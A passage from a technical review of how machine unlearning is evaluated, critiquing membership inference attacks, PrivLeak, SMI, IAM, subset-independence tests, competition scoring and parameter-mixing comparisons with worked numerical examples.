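| Research papers from February and March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last pair takes members and non-members from neighbouring months to try to remove the problem. This nearly worked, but topics change even in a month. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from the other month to mention GPT-4, which came out that March, or to contain a term linked to a conference deadline. Das and colleagues conclude that high scores on these test sets are no evidence that a model leaks its training data, and that nobody can rely on such attacks to audit unlearning.

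PrivLeak is partly protected because it uses a retrained model as its reference, so a perfectly unlearned model still scores zero. But its scale changes with the held-out passages. Suppose the attack's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and memorising a passage makes it one standard deviation more familiar to the model. For a model that has unlearned nothing, the table shows three cases that differ only in the held-out passages.

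| Forgotten passages, compared with held-out ones | AUC, retrained | AUC, nothing unlearned | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference in kind | 0.500 | 0.240 | −52% |
| More familiar by two standard deviations | 0.079 | 0.017 | −78% |
| Less familiar by two standard deviations | 0.921 | 0.760 | −17% |

The model has memorized the data equally well in all three cases, yet PrivLeak makes the leak look more than four times as large in the second as in the third. PrivLeak scores from different datasets are therefore comparable only if the retrained models' AUCs are similar. Retraining a large pretrained model is usually too expensive. If an evaluator instead assumes that the retrained model's AUC is 0.50, even a perfectly unlearned model would get a PrivLeak of −84% in the second case and +84% in the third.

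Lee and colleagues avoided most of this for the news articles by dividing them at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, and they note that differences between the sets can still move it away from 0.50. Mandal and Gottwald had the same problem with pictures. They planned to compare losses on retained and forgotten categories, but had to leave out both autoencoders because the losses already differed before unlearning.

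WikiMIA is still used. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new attack on it, although it also uses the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile's training and test sets.

### A strong attack on larger models

Duan and colleagues trained no shadow models for their attacks, so their results don't show whether the attacks were too weak or the models contained little information about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues came closest to answering this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style language models on web text and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 shadow models for each attack. Members and non-members were random halves of the same data, so they did not differ systematically in date or topic.

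Each model made one training pass over about 20 tokens of text per parameter, as a developer with a fixed budget might choose.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every model size, so pretrained models do leak membership, and attacks that use less compute fail partly because of their own limitations. But LiRA's AUC never reached 0.70 and was 0.553 against the largest model. On MUSE's reversed scale, that would be a PrivLeak of about −11% before any unlearning, which leaves little room to tell a good unlearning method from a useless one. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not in it.

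Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC considerably. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. This fits Duan and colleagues' first explanation and helps explain why attacks work so well on fine-tuned models, such as those in MUSE or the PaLM 2 experiment, and so poorly on pretraining data.

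The attack's success did not rise or fall steadily with model size, and Hayes and colleagues could not fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. When every model trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones were more vulnerable. The largest had about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the results are weak evidence about those. The results are also averages across texts, and longer texts and those the model saw late in training tended to be easier to identify.

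Hayes and colleagues then found that the model could not reproduce the texts that LiRA had correctly identified. Even for the easiest of them, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining the next 50. An attack can therefore detect that a model trained on a text even when the model cannot reproduce it, so tests of detection and reproduction are poor substitutes for each other.

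### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of the many existing measures on models whose training history they knew. They used a language model with a billion parameters and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors.

*Faithfulness* is how well a measure separates models that learned the facts in the forget set from models that did not. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models of each kind, some on paraphrases or biographies instead of questions and answers. They then calculated each measure's AUC for distinguishing the two groups.

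*Robustness* is how well a verdict of successful unlearning still holds after the model is quantized or relearns the forget set. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and it should not bring forgotten knowledge back. In relearning, the model trains on the forget set again, and a truly unlearned model should learn the facts no faster than a retrained model, which never saw them. If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the robustness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 unlearned models and excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that the measure did not count as unlearned.

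| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Attack: loss adjusted for compressibility | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Attack: Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
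| Attack: loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Attack: Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the prompt must include for the model to complete the rest, and exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% Prob that adjusts each token's score for how predictable the text is at that point.

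Three of the four attacks are among the most faithful measures, so they can detect training. These models had learned the forget set through fine-tuning, and attacks on fine-tuned data work well before unlearning. The attacks' main weakness is that quantizing a model can change their results. Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier case in which PrivLeak counted a model as successfully unlearned, but no longer did after the model was quantized. They warn against relying on attacks alone.

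The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacks. It defines a faithful measure as one that detects *knowledge* of the forget set, which extraction strength is designed to do, while a membership attack is meant to detect training on particular examples. An insensitive measure can also score well on robustness. Dorna and colleagues point out that a measure with a constant value would be perfectly robust, which is why their overall score also depends on faithfulness. If quantization restores a faint trace of the forget set, an attack based on probabilities may detect it while a cruder measure does not, and the attack will look less robust. The plain probability of the answer has much the same weakness as the attacks, which suggests that the weakness comes more from using raw probabilities than from testing membership.

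If Dorna and colleagues had ranked unlearning methods by measures of knowledge alone, without the attacks, gradient difference would have come first, although it made the forgotten examples easier to detect. This method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. It scored 0.97 for forgetting, where higher means less knowledge, while the retrained model scored only 0.31. On the privacy score, which combines four attacks and takes the retrained model as the target, gradient difference got 0.003, compared with 0.10 for the model before unlearning.

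*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats the evaluation with 13 measures for models that handle both images and text. Min-K%++ again came last overall, while BLEU, a simple count of matching word sequences, came first. However, the attacks were less robust to relearning than to quantization, the reverse of what Dorna and colleagues found for most of the attacks they tested. Two measures, based on filling in blanks and on classification, were very robust but poor at distinguishing models with the knowledge from models without it, so their stable results are of little use.

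## Forgotten examples as a third group

An attack that works well before unlearning can still mislead evaluators afterwards. In a common version of the test, evaluators train the attack only on retained and unseen examples, and forgotten examples may resemble neither. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that because of this mismatch, a failed attack does not imply forgetting, and that the resulting error is unavoidable.

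A failed attack does prove little, since over-unlearned examples can also pass such a test. The claim that the error is unavoidable is much weaker. It relies on the idea that training pulls a model towards members and leaves non-members alone, while unlearning pushes it away from forgotten examples. This describes gradient ascent but not retraining, which never uses the forget set.

### The error bound

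Sun and colleagues support the claim with an upper limit on the attack's error rate on the forget set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on the forget set ≤ R + √(2(χ² + 1)/(mδ)) + √(D/2).

- R is the attack's error rate on the m examples it trained on.
- The middle term allows for the limited number of those examples. The quantity χ² measures how far training moved the attack from its starting point, so a higher value leaves more room for overfitting. With m = 20,000, δ = 0.05 and χ² = 4, this term is 0.10.
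- The last term is the mismatch. D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between how common an output is in the attack's training data and how common it is among forgotten examples. If the largest ratio is 2, D is 0.69 and the term is 0.59.

An error can be zero even when its upper bound is large. Suppose the model's confidence is above 0.90 on every member, between 0.50 and 0.80 on every non-member, and between 0.60 and 0.70 on every forgotten example. An attack that answers "member" when confidence is above 0.85 labels all the forgotten examples "non-member". If the model has truly forgotten them, the error is zero. But D is infinite because no forgotten example has the high confidence typical of members, so the bound allows an error of any size.

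The mismatch term can also be large after perfect unlearning. If the forget set is a random sample and the company retrains from scratch, forgotten and unseen examples have the same distribution of outputs. The attack's training data still differs from both, because half of it consists of members. If the most member-like output is three times as common among members as among non-members, it is twice as common in the attack's training data as in the forget set, which gives the value of 0.59 above. The term falls to zero only if members and non-members have the same distribution of outputs, in which case the attack can't tell them apart.

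The paper's statement that forgotten examples occupy fundamentally different positions from non-members is also wrong for retraining, because forgotten examples are non-members of the retrained model. The mismatch does exist for approximate methods, but evaluators can avoid it by training the attack on shadow models that have themselves unlearned examples, as U-LiRA and RULI do. Sun and colleagues object to the computation this requires, since it takes tens of shadow models.

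### Estimating a share instead of judging each example

Sun and colleagues' alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), makes one estimate for the whole forget set. It uses features, the numbers a network computes from each example, and treats the forget set as a blend:

forgotten ≈ (1 − ρ) · members + ρ · non-members.

The share ρ is 0 if the forget set still looks like training data and 1 if it looks entirely unseen. The evaluator needs the model's features for some members, some non-members and the forget set, but doesn't need shadow models.

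Suppose the only feature averages 8 for members, 4 for non-members and 5 for the forget set. Then ρ = (8 − 5)/(8 − 4) = 0.75.

To see how much ρ depends on chance, the evaluator repeatedly resamples the forget set with replacement and recalculates ρ. If the forget set has four examples with values 3, 4, 5 and 8, one draw might be 3, 3, 5 and 8, which gives a ρ of 0.81. Another might be 4, 5, 8 and 8, which gives 0.44. Sun and colleagues report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these results. With 400 examples of the same spread, that range would be about 0.71 to 0.79.

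The method has two versions. SMI-M works much like the example, but first applies a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. This lets the averages reflect the shape of a distribution as well as its centre. Plain SMI finds the ρ that best reproduces the forget set's covariance, which describes how the set's features spread and vary together.

Matching the spread can give two values of ρ. If members and non-members in the example both have a variance of 1, the variance of the blend is 1 + 16ρ(1 − ρ). This equals 4 at both ρ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.25, so plain SMI could not distinguish a set that is three quarters forgotten from one that is a quarter forgotten. These two proportions give different variances when the two groups differ in spread, as they probably do in most trained networks.

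### Outside the mixture

Over-unlearned examples may not fit any mixture of members and non-members. If the forget set in the example averaged 2, the formula would give (8 − 2)/(8 − 4) = 1.5. SMI restricts ρ to between 0 and 1, so it would report 1, or complete forgetting, for examples that an attacker could easily pick out. Sun and colleagues criticise ordinary attacks for the same mistake.

In an extreme case, they faked unlearning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and the estimate came out far above 10. They argue that such a value is a sign that something is wrong, but an evaluator will see it only if they lift the restriction on ρ.

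Opposite failures can also cancel out. If half the forget set stays at 8 and the other half drops to 0, the average is 4 and ρ is 1, although the model still remembers half the examples and has over-unlearned the rest. The distance between the forget set and the best-fitting mixture could reveal this if the kernel is sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Sun and colleagues report a distance of about 0.1 on normalised features, which they take as indirect support for the mixture. It would be useful for evaluators to report this distance with every estimate of ρ.

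### How SMI compared with attacks

Sun and colleagues tested SMI on models retrained without a random 5% or 10% of their data, so the correct score was always 100%. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. The baselines were random guessing and six attacks, including LiRA, RULI and IAM. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced IAM, which is designed to measure partial forgetting. Each attack's score is the share of the forget set it labelled "non-member".

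| Network, dataset and share removed | SMI-M | SMI | LiRA | RULI | IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 5% | 89.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, 5% | 92.6% | 81.2% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Vision transformer, CINIC-10, 10% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.5% | 89.8% | 41.0% |

SMI-M came closest to 100% in all 12 combinations tested, with errors of 6 to 10 points. But the correct answer was 100% every time, so a method that always returned 100% would have had no error. The comparison also covers only retraining, where forgotten examples do not form a third group.

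The scoring also puts the attacks at a disadvantage. Suppose an attack answers "member" for 90% of members and 12% of unseen examples. After perfect retraining it will also answer "member" for about 12% of the forget set, which gives a score of 88%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

share that looks unseen = (90 − 12)/(90 − 12) = 100%.

The first 12 is the rate on the forget set, and the second is the rate on unseen examples. SMI makes this kind of correction automatically because it compares the forget set with both groups, but the attacks' scores are raw counts.

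Some baselines also seem to have been faulty. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and 5% removed, the RMIA attack had false positive and false negative rates of about 88%, so reversing its answers would have made it about 88% accurate. On CINIC-10 with 5% removed, three attacks have identical figures for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which looks like a copying error. SMI-M's lead of 1 to 14 points over LiRA is therefore better evidence than its much larger lead over some of the other attacks.

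For approximate methods on CIFAR-100, again with ResNet-18 and 5% of the data removed, SMI-M estimated that 76% of the forget set looked unseen after SCRUB, 63% after fine-tuning on the retain set and 33% after Fisher Forgetting. This order is plausible, but nobody knows the correct values. The estimates also depend on the kernel's width, which determines how close two examples must be to count as similar. Reducing the width to a quarter of its default lowered the estimate for the retrained model from 90% to 24%.

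SMI's clearest advantage is its speed. On CIFAR-100, running the data through the model took 45 seconds, and SMI-M took another 4 seconds, including 200 resamples. Training one shadow model took 41 minutes, so training the eight that each shadow-model attack used in the runtime comparison would take about five and a half hours.

The saving comes with a loss of detail. SMI's estimates became stable only with about 200 forgotten images, or 20 per class, and Sun and colleagues concede that attacks with shadow models work better on a single example. SMI could be used to check a large batch of deletions, but not to determine whether the model had forgotten one person's record.

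### Scoring each example by degree

A mixture treats every forgotten example as either fully remembered or fully forgotten. Approximate unlearning may instead weaken the model's memory of all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that membership is yes-or-no only under exact unlearning, and give each example a membership score between 0 and 1. An example's *unlearning completeness* is one minus this score.

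IAM calculates the score in four steps:

1. The evaluator converts the model's confidence p in the correct label to −ln(−ln p), which spreads out values close to 1. In practice, IAM uses a version of this formula that keeps the values from becoming extreme.
2. The evaluator does this for the original model, which trained on the example, and for a shadow model that did not. These two values mark the remembered and unseen ends of a scale.
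3. The evaluator places a series of levels between the ends and estimates, for each, the probability that a typical value at that level is lower than the unlearned model's.
4. The evaluator averages these probabilities, giving more weight to levels nearer the remembered end.

With four levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05, the score is (0.95 + 1.60 + 0.90 + 0.20)/10 = 0.365, and completeness is about 64%. Wang and colleagues use 100 steps.

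IAM needs the original model and at least one shadow model. However, another variant replaces the original model's value with the shadow model's average on its own training data. A single shadow model is not enough to measure how much models vary on one example, so IAM uses the variation across examples instead. This assumes the two kinds of variation are similar.

Wang and colleagues first retrained models without 500 random images and tested how well each method separated these from the retained images. With one shadow model each, IAM had an AUC of 90.9% on CIFAR-100 and LiRA had 87.9%. On CIFAR-10, IAM had 67.1% and LiRA had 63.4%.

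Testing partial forgetting was harder, because no one knows how much of an example an approximate method has removed. Wang and colleagues therefore started with shadow models trained on none of the original model's data, then trained them on it and saved 20 versions along the way. They gave every image a true score of 1/20 in the first version, 2/20 in the next, and so on. The rank correlation between these values and IAM's scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10. LiRA's correlations were 0.64 and 0.25.

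This test assumes that forgetting is the reverse of learning, and that a model learns all images at the same pace. A network usually learns a typical picture of a cat long before a mislabelled one, so a quarter of the way through training it may have fully learned one and hardly started on the other. The test would still give both a true score of 0.25. The correlations therefore show that IAM tracks the progress of training, but not that it measures how much of a particular example remains.

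IAM detected two sham methods on Llama-2, which Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on BBC news articles. One added an instruction telling the model to act as if it didn't know the articles, and the other put a corrupted copy in front of each article. Neither changed the model's weights. The articles it was supposed to forget still had average membership scores of about 0.9, compared with 0.33 after real retraining. The 0.33 also shows that the scale is not exact, since articles a model never trained on should score close to 0.

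IAM also fails to detect over-unlearning. If the unlearned model's confidence on an example is far below that of a model that never saw it, that confidence falls below every level on the scale. The membership score is then close to 0, and IAM reports complete forgetting.

### An attack with three possible answers

The three-way attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, which queries both the original and the unlearned model, gives forgotten examples a class of their own. Hayes and colleagues had briefly tried the same sorting with the unlearned model alone. They could identify retained examples easily but could not separate the other two groups. The newer attack uses the difference and the sum of the two models' confidences in the correct label. These invented values show why it needs both:

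| Example | Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Forgotten | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| Unseen | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.60 |

An attacker can't tell the retained example from the unseen one using the difference alone, or the forgotten example from the unseen one using the sum alone. A small neural network learns to combine the two by training on a shadow model's outputs before and after unlearning. The attacker needs similar data and access to both versions of the target model, but doesn't need its weights or need to know which unlearning method was used. When the shadow model used a different method from the target, the attack's overall F1 score fell by less than 8 points.

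On CIFAR-100 models retrained from scratch, the attack's overall F1 score was 80%, compared with 57% for an ordinary attack run separately on the two versions. On TinyImageNet, its score for forgotten examples was 91%.

The attack no longer has to put forgotten examples in a class that may not fit them. But like other attacks that use both versions of the model, it succeeds even against retraining, and the paper leaves its use as a measure of unlearning to future work. The main tests used equal numbers from the three groups, and the attack became less accurate when forgotten examples were much rarer than the others, as they usually are in practice.

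### Testing a whole subset at once

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, avoid classifying single examples altogether. They reason that images used in the same training run influence one another's features through the shared weights, and that this leaves a statistical dependence among them. Their test has four steps:

1. The evaluator splits a subset of the forget set into two equal halves and records the model's features for each image.
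2. The evaluator calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two lists of paired observations. It is close to zero when the lists are independent.
3. The evaluator shuffles one half 200 times and recalculates the value each time.
4. The evaluator does the same for a subset known to be in the training data and for one known to be outside it, and checks which set of 200 values the forgotten subset's values resemble more.

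The test requires access to the model's features and two small reference sets, but no labels, shadow models or retrained model. On CIFAR-10 networks retrained without 10% of the data, it classified subsets of 1,000 images with an F1 score of 0.95. Maximum mean discrepancy, the kind of distance SMI-M uses, scored 0.70 on the same task. On a simpler network, the test scored only 0.66.

It is doubtful that the test measures dependence. HSIC is designed for real pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person, and shuffling one list shows what values arise when the pairs mean nothing. Here the pairs mean nothing from the start, because the evaluator matches each image with an arbitrary image from the other half. With the kernel that Zhang and colleagues use, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly

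v₁ · v₂ / (n − 1),

where n is the number of images in each half and v is one minus the average similarity between two different images in the same half. With 500 images in each half, v might be 0.5 for training images and 0.4 for unseen ones. The averages would be 0.00050 and 0.00032, even with no dependence between the halves.

The test therefore seems to measure how widely the features are spread. That spread can still separate training images from unseen ones, since training tends to push the classes apart. But the theoretical explanation does not hold, because Zhang and colleagues' proof removes some terms on the grounds that images drawn from the two halves are independent, yet keeps others that should be removed for the same reason.

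The doubt matters when researchers use the test to judge approximate unlearning methods. Zhang and colleagues applied four such methods to a CIFAR-10 classifier to remove 10% of the data, then tested 100 forgotten subsets of 1,000 images. Three of the methods are shown here alongside retraining. One method, Unroll, adds the forget set's gradients back to the weights.

| Method | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on forget set | Attack success | Subsets classified as unseen |
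|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98.6% | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.8% | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

The attack's success was almost the same for all four, although Unroll left nearly every subset looking like training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Unroll would have passed existing measures. This is true of the attack but not of accuracy, because Unroll's model classified forgotten images almost as well as retained ones, while the retrained model was about five points worse on the forgotten ones.

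Random labelling also failed to match retraining by the same comparison, yet the two scored almost equally on the subset test. Random labels may have narrowed the spread of the forgotten images' features without making the model forget the images.

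## Comparing methods at equal usefulness

A low attack score may mean only that unlearning has ruined the model, as Amnesiac Unlearning did in Becker and Liebig's experiment. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from materials science. Gradient ascent raised the error on the forgotten data above a retrained model's, which could be mistaken for thorough forgetting, but it also raised the error on unseen data above the original model's.

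Milder damage can also distort a comparison. Most methods have a setting, such as the number of training steps, that controls how strongly they change the model. A stronger change usually lowers both attack accuracy and test accuracy. In this invented example, the forget set is a random sample, so the ideal attack accuracy is 50%.

| | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 92% |
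| Method A, usual setting | 52% | 80% |
| Method B, usual setting | 55% | 90% |
| Method A, weaker setting | 61% | 88% |
| Method B, stronger setting | 53% | 88% |

At the usual settings, method A has the better attack score, but it lowers test accuracy by 12 points. When both methods are tuned to 88% test accuracy, B is clearly better. The comparison should also cover accuracy on the retain set, since a method can preserve one accuracy and damage the other.

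### The score in the 2023 competition

One way to account for usefulness is to include it in the score. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) did this for the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as they describe in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* The competition drew 1,121 teams and produced the two methods that later resisted U-LiRA in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark.

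Entrants had to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces. The organisers used face images from the CASIA-SURF dataset, sorted into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and no person appeared in both the forget and retain sets. Entrants submitted code without seeing the data or the attacks, and the code had to run in about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

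The organisers measured forgetting in five steps:

1. They ran each entry 512 times and trained 512 other models from scratch without the forget set.
2. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct label, on the same logarithmic scale that U-LiRA uses.
3. They tried many simple rules for telling unlearned models from retrained ones by this number. Some rules use one cutoff. Others use two, and assign values between them to whichever group of models is more tightly clustered.
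4. They converted each rule's error rates into an estimate of epsilon, the parameter from certified unlearning, and kept the highest estimate. If a rule mistakes a share a of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share b of the retrained models for unlearned ones, the estimate is the larger of ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a).
5. They gave each photograph 1 point if its epsilon was below 0.5, and halved the points for every further 0.5. The forgetting score F is the average over the forget set.

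Suppose the best rule for one photograph misclassifies 30% of the unlearned models as retrained and 10% of the retrained models as unlearned. With a negligible δ, the two values are ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 and ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. Epsilon is the larger value, 1.95, and the photograph scores an eighth of a point. If no rule does better than chance, epsilon is 0 and the photograph scores a full point.

The final score also includes accuracy relative to retraining:

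final score = F · (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) · (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained).

A ruined model already scores worse on F alone, because its confidence on the forgotten photographs differs from a retrained model's. The two ratios add a check on the rest of the data.

### How stable the ranking was

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the evaluation more carefully for seven of the top eight entries. In the most thorough version, they trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, a total of 20,480 of each kind.

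Most of the entries first erase part of the network and then repair it by training on the retain set. The entry with the highest F, by Sebastian Oleszko, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest absolute values. The accuracy ratios also reduced its score the most. Several entries beat SCRUB, SalUn and other published methods on both F and the final score. That comparison favours the entries, because their developers had spent weeks improving this score, while the organisers tuned the published methods over a small grid of settings.

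The ranking hardly depended on how the organisers ran the evaluation. It stayed the same when they reused trained models between repetitions, and when they chose the cutoffs on one group of models and tested them on another. The exception was the version that needs the least compute, which starts every unlearning run from a single original model. It gave one entry, Fanchuan, too low an F. The competition had used this version, so its official ranking is less reliable than the later one.

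The choice of data mattered more. On a set of handwritten characters, with only light tuning, some of the top entries no longer beat the published methods. The organisers found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan. A simple population attack also ranked the entries differently from F, but its results varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

### What a single number hides

When the three parts are multiplied, a large enough gain in forgetting can offset almost any loss of accuracy. A method with an F of 0.16 that keeps only three quarters of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets scores 0.16 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.09. A method with an F of 0.08 and no loss of accuracy scores only 0.08, though few companies would prefer the first method.

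F also barely measures the risk to the people who are most exposed. A photograph with an epsilon of 4 adds 1/256 of a point and one with an epsilon of 6 adds 1/4096, so the difference hardly changes the average. Forget, one of the top entries, left very few photographs with an epsilon above 4, unlike its main rivals, but this barely raised its score. The organisers had considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but that made many methods hard to tell apart.

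Overall accuracy has a similar weakness here. One age group was by far the most common in the data, so a model could become much worse at recognising the rarer groups with little effect on the accuracy ratios.

Averaging the measures does not avoid the problem. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) uses the average gap, which Fan and colleagues introduced. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the data removed, the average gap from retraining was 12.31 points. The separate gaps were 1.27 points for accuracy on the forget set, 17.35 on the retain set, 10.33 on the test set and 20.29 for the membership inference attack. A method that was 12.31 points off on each measure would have the same average gap.

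### Mixing the original model back in

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose making all the models equally useful first and then comparing only how much they removed. To do this, they mix the parameters from before unlearning, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

mixed parameters = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ.

Setting α = 1 gives the unlearned model, and α = 0 gives the original. If unlearning changed a weight from 2.0 to 1.0, then α = 0.3 gives 1.7. The comparison uses, for each method, the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a chosen share τ of the original's score on retained data. The value of τ is 0.95 for the small model Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2.

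Wang and colleagues score both retained and forgotten data by extraction strength, which also came first in Dorna and colleagues' comparison. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength is about 0.7. They chose this measure from five candidates by trying to recover the forgotten knowledge, for example with manipulative prompts or brief retraining on the forget set. A good measure should rank models in much the same order before and after these attempts, and extraction strength came closest overall. Extraction strength does not test membership, but the matching step would also work with a membership inference attack.

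The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2 after it unlearned 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. The second method is gradient ascent with an added penalty that keeps the model's answers on retained data close to the original model's. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards a random direction.

| Method | Retained data, before mixing | Forgotten data, before mixing | Retained data, after mixing | Forgotten data, after mixing |
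|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, NPO removed the least of the four methods, and the other three tied for first. After mixing, NPO was a close second and gradient ascent was last by a wide margin. The ranking also depends on the model. On Phi-1.5, gradient ascent had the lowest score on forgotten data of all six methods tested. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, though, because gradient ascent did much worse on paraphrased questions.

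### Problems with mixing

The matched models were not quite equally useful. With τ = 0.90, each should have scored at least 0.745 on retained data, but three of the four fell short, while gradient ascent exceeded the target. The three may have fallen short because the search returns the last α it tried, even if that value failed the test. The difference is probably too small to change gradient ascent's rank, but it could matter if the methods' results were closer.

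Mixing can only move a model closer to the original, so it cannot add damage to a mildly changed one. When Wang and colleagues lowered τ to 0.4, NPO still scored 0.54 on retained data while the other methods scored between 0.30 and 0.35, so the test was harder for NPO.

The threshold τ can also change how the methods rank. In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2, gradient ascent is third of six methods at τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.6 but last at τ = 0.9, although they state that the ranking does not change with τ.

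A more basic objection is that mixing may restore the removed data. After mixing, gradient ascent's score on forgotten data rose from 0.00 to 0.70, about nine tenths of the original model's score. This is a fair judgement on the method, since it means that gradient ascent could not remove the data without destroying much else. But the mixed score does not describe the model that the method produced, which a company might release unmixed. A company that releases the mixed model to regain usefulness has put back parameters learned partly from the data it was asked to delete, and any privacy test has to be run on that model.

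Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to matching by tuning, because tuning is resource-intensive, differs from method to method and can change a model's behaviour abruptly. But methods still need tuning when mixing is used. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the mixed score on forgotten data ranged from 0.10 to 0.70, depending on the weight of the penalty. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of five lowered that score from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised the score on retained data. A method may therefore rank low only because it was poorly tuned.

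Finally, Wang and colleagues treat a lower score on forgotten data as better, without using a retrained model as a reference. Comparing methods at equal usefulness does not correct this "lower is better" mistake. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) points out that over-unlearning can do harm even when a model stays useful. Suppose someone wants a model to forget a recession so that it forecasts as people did beforehand, when they put the chance of a recession at 20%. An over-unlearned model would give a figure below 20%.

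Later papers use this approach with different thresholds. *GRU* (2025) compares methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the model's original usefulness, so readers can at least see whether the ranking depends on the threshold. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) allows a 10% loss of usefulness for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2, the reverse of the thresholds above.

### Minimum standards

A simpler rule is to exclude any model that has lost too much. *CALIBURN* (2026) accepts a drop in usefulness of up to 15%. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe a contest that combined a minimum standard with an average. Teams had to make language models forget invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. The final score was the average of three numbers:

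- a task score for forgetting some documents and keeping others;
- an attack score, 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|, which is 1 when the attack does no better than chance;
- accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, entries also had to keep 75% of the original MMLU accuracy, which meant a score above 0.371.

| Team | Task score | Attack score | MMLU | Average |
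|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

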